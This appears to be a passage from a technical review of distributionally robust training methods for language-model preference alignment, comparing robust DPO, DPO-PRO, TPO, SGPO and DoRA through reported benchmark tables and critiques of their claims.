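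The method can prepare the model for a larger share of news here because the training data contain some. If all the pairs came from Reddit, reweighting them could not teach the model what a good news summary looks like, so the earlier problem of coverage would remain. With Wasserstein distances, the opponent can move examples into regions without data, but only within the radius.

### Changes in the prompts

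*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies DRO to reward models, PPO and DPO to maintain performance when the prompts change. Each training step takes a small batch of pairs and shifts weight towards those with the highest loss. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the two pairs with the lowest loss get no weight, and the weight of the pair with the highest loss rises from 10% to 30%.

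They trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference collection, and tested how accurately it ranked pairs from other datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, HHH covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains multi-turn conversations.

| ρ | Reward model: RewardBench | DPO: Unified-Feedback (familiar) | DPO: HHH | DPO: MT-Bench |
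|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

Robust DPO gained up to 3.3 points on MT-Bench and 1.4 on HHH. But it gained more, 3.6 points, on new pairs from the familiar collection, where a worst-case objective would normally reduce performance. The extra weight on hard pairs may have improved training in general, rather than protecting the model against a shift. With PPO, the gains on the two unfamiliar datasets were 1.2 and 1.7 points at a radius of ρ = 0.1, and at most 1 point at larger radii.

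The reward model's average gain at ρ = 0.2 was small, but its accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while its accuracy on difficult chat pairs fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. Mandal and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance why DRO should help with reasoning. These tests measure how well a model ranks existing responses, which can improve even as the responses it writes get worse.

### Unreliable labels

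DPO-PRO guards only against errors in the preference labels. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can control the prompts and responses they collect, but people and model judges will keep disagreeing and making mistakes however much data there is.

The method starts from an estimate q of the probability that the first response in a pair is better, for example from repeated votes by a judge. If the model already favours that response, the worst case within the allowed distance is

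p̂ = q − √(ρ · q(1 − q))

with a minimum of 0. For q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, p̂ is about 0.56, so training aims for much less confidence. For q = 0.99, p̂ is still 0.96. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, q is 0 or 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DPO, unless developers soften the labels first.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback after flipping some of the preferences. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's response over the dataset's chosen one. Dr. DPO is an earlier method meant to be robust to noisy preference pairs.

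| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |

DPO-PRO was ahead only when 60% of the preferences were reversed. At that level most labels are wrong, so any method that learns less from them has an advantage. DPO-PRO did better when judged by a reward model, ranking first with no preferences reversed and with 60% reversed, but it trailed both other methods at 30%.

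In a second test, a model wrote scoring rules for deciding which mothers a health programme should telephone. With no preferences flipped, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% flipped, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. It's hard to see why worse labels would raise DPO-PRO's win rate by 29 points, so these scores may vary a lot by chance. Neither test involves a new kind of task.

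### Groups, prompts and preferences together

Jian and Yang's method, TPO, uses a separate radius for each kind of shift. For group shifts, it gives more weight to the groups of examples with the highest loss. For prompt shifts, it slightly alters the numbers that represent each prompt, in the direction that most increases the loss. For preference shifts, it assumes that up to a share ρ of the labels could be wrong, which adds a penalty of ρ times the margin whenever the margin is positive. The loss is then lowest at a margin of ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.9 for ρ = 0.05, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

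The test is built from a dataset of emotional texts and includes three kinds of shift. The group shift changes the mix of six clusters of similar examples, the prompt shift replaces words with synonyms, and the preference shift changes the balance between two reward functions. The table shows the percentage of pairs that Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked correctly. WDPO is an earlier method that puts one Wasserstein limit on the whole preference distribution.

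| Method | Familiar | Group | Prompt | Preference | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| TPO, group part only | 84.9 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| TPO, prompt part only | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| TPO, preference part only | 85.6 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| TPO | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

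DPO lost 4.3 points when all three shifts occurred together, and TPO lost 1.7. Under this combined shift, accuracy in the worst group was 79.9% for TPO and 76.4% for DPO. But the parts of TPO don't always help most with the shifts they target, since the prompt part helped more than the preference part when preferences changed. Altering the prompts may help mainly by reducing overfitting in general.

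The earlier robust methods did not help the second model, Llama-3.2-1B. Under the combined shift, it scored 87.4% with DPO, 86.7% with WDPO and 85.5% with Dr. DPO. TPO again had the best average accuracy. These results all come from very small models, and replacing words with synonyms is a much smaller change than moving from Reddit posts to news articles.

### Worst-case training on the model's own labels

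Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO) combines DRO with self-labelling. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower responds. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the leader is the policy and the follower is a worst-case distribution of preferences. For each pair, the gap ξ is the margin in the DPO loss. The objective is

max over π, min over α with W₁(α, gaps under π) ≤ ε, of E_{ξ~α}[log σ(ξ)]

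W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, so the follower can change the gaps by at most ε on average. It changes only the gaps, not the prompts or responses.

Chu and colleagues define regret as how far a policy's score on a shifted distribution falls below the best score any policy could achieve there. They state that SGPO's regret is at most 2ε for any shift of size ε or less, while DPO's is at least δ − 2ε for a shift of size δ. The proofs assume a closed and bounded set of policies, rewards that vary continuously with the policy, and an exact solution to the game.

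SGPO's claimed advantage over DPO doesn't hold up. One of the SGPO paper's own lemmas shows that, if gaps can take any value, the worst-case loss is the DPO loss plus ε, which is the same for every policy. SGPO and DPO therefore have the same optimum and can't differ in regret. The definition of regret is also faulty, because the score depends only on the distribution of gaps. For any given distribution, every policy has the same score and zero regret.

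The algorithm Chu and colleagues tested, SSAPO, does differ from DPO because it keeps the gaps within a limited range and approximates the loss with a few straight lines. They argue that real training needs such limits for stability. Any benefit must therefore come from these changes, so the experiments matter more than the bound.

SSAPO starts with DPO on 2,000 labelled UltraFeedback pairs, about 3% of the dataset. GPT-4 wrote these labels, though Chu and colleagues call them human. The model then writes and ranks responses to 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 further prompts in three rounds, training against the worst-case gaps each time. The table shows length-corrected percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. SPA also labels its own pairs, using the implicit reward, but has no worst-case step.

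| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the 2,000 pairs | 9.0 | 20.6 |
| SPA | 15.4 | 21.9 |
| SSAPO | 24.4 | 33.3 |

Only part of SSAPO's lead comes from the worst-case step. Mistral reached 19.8% with ε = 0, which removes that step, and 23.2% with ε = 0.05. The gain in chat didn't carry over to MT-Bench, which includes mathematics and coding. Mistral scored 6.68 out of 10 there with SSAPO, compared with 6.94 with SPA and 6.81 with DPO alone.

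The scores also vary in ways that are hard to explain. When Chu and colleagues flipped a quarter of the initial labels, Mistral's win rate fell from 26.9% to 19.7%, but Llama's rose from 33.3% to 43.7%. Chu and colleagues suggest that the noise prevented overfitting. Another possible explanation is that results vary by about ten points between runs, which would make most of the differences in the table uncertain.

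*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes a related game that uses disagreement between several preference models. The follower sees the leader's answer and tries to write a better one, looking for answers on which the models disagree, while the leader tries to limit that disagreement. This could steer a policy away from answers that the preference models can't assess reliably, but it can't reveal an error that they all share.

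### Giving less weight to doubtful synthetic data

Plain DRO gives the most weight to the examples with the highest loss, and some of those are bad data. In a common version, an example's weight is proportional to e^(loss/λ). At λ = 1, a mislabelled pair with a loss of 3 gets about 12 times the weight of a correct pair with a loss of 0.5.

*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) addresses this with DoRA, a method that estimates how closely each example resembles what people prefer. DoRA trains small classifiers to distinguish the preferred responses from the others, then multiplies each example's loss by a factor h before the worst-case weighting. The factor is larger when the example's responses look like the preferred ones. If h is 0.2 for the mislabelled pair and 1 for the correct one, the mislabelled pair has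 only about a fifth as much influence.

Zhu and colleagues imitated a mixed dataset by adding two responses from another Mistral model to each original pair. They trained Mistral-7B with methods that learn from ranked lists of responses. The table shows the percentage of times GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen one.

| Method and task | Ordinary | Plain DRO | Weighting only | DoRA |
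|---|---|---|---|---|
| List version of DPO, dialogue | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| List version of DPO, summaries | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| LIRE, summaries | 82.5 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

Plain DRO lowered LIRE's win rate by 8 points on dialogue and 12 on summaries, and DoRA recovered most or all of the loss. After training on UltraFeedback, DoRA raised LIRE's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.7% to 31.3%, but lowered DPO's from 18.8% to 18.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers worked less well on UltraFeedback because its chosen responses come from several models.

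DoRA deals with response shift, so it would need examples of preferred responses in the new domain to help with a new task. A classifier trained on Reddit summaries might give good news summaries a low weight because they don't look like Reddit summaries.

### How large should the uncertainty set be?

A standing objection to DRO is that a large uncertainty set makes the policy too cautious, while a small one may miss the real shift. Kim and colleagues argue that an opponent who can change everything can put weight on prompts and responses that hardly ever occur, and that preparing for them slows learning on the data the model encounters. The reward models from Mandal and colleagues are a clear example of the problem with large sets, because their accuracy fell below chance at ρ = 1.0.

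The proposed remedies all limit the worst case that training considers. DPO-PRO allows only the labels to change, so it doesn't protect against changes in the prompts. TPO sets a separate limit for each kind of shift, which adds settings to tune. DoRA reduces the influence of doubtful examples, though Zhu and colleagues accept that caution may bring little benefit when the data are clean. Chu and colleagues recommend a small radius, ε = 0.01 by default, after finding that ε = 0.1 was too pessimistic.

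Such a small radius allows for very few wrong labels. For example, if every gap were 0.4, reversing a label would move its gap by 0.8, so ε = 0.01 would allow for errors in about 1% of the labels. The test that flipped a quarter of the labels introduced far more errors than that.

No single radius suits every test either. In the experiments by Mandal and colleagues, the best value was 0.2 for the reward model, 0.4 for DPO on MT-Bench and 0.8 for DPO on HHH. A developer would need labelled examples of the new task to choose well, and could also train on those examples.

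A further criticism is that robust training needs too much data. In response, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the squared error in the policy's parameters can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Earlier analyses of robust DPO gave a rate of 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, the bound on the squared error would therefore fall by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

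### Worst-case objectives or self-generated data?

None of these studies compares a worst-case objective with self-generated data on the same unfamiliar task. Chu and colleagues come close by training on self-labelled data with and without the worst-case step, but their training and test prompts are mostly general chat.

Jian and Yang also tested TPO on tasks unlike ordinary chat. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own responses, labelled by an outside reward model, and compared TPO with DPO. With one setting of TPO, the score for following precise instructions rose from 75.4% to 79.6%. On five other benchmarks, including mathematics and graduate-level science, TPO led by 0 to 1.2 points. Both models were trained on self-generated responses, so the test measures what the objective adds to such data, not whether the objective or the data helps more.

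Sahu and Wells's method also trains on new responses from the current model, scored by a reward model. They report that it beat earlier robust and ordinary methods on mixtures of preferences that were not used in training. DPO learns from fixed responses, so any advantage over robust versions of DPO could come partly from the new responses rather than the objective.

Researchers could separate the effect of the objective from that of the data by testing four models on news. They could train the first pair on Reddit preferences alone, using DPO for one model and a robust objective for the other. They could train the second pair in the same way, but add news summaries that the model had written and labelled itself.
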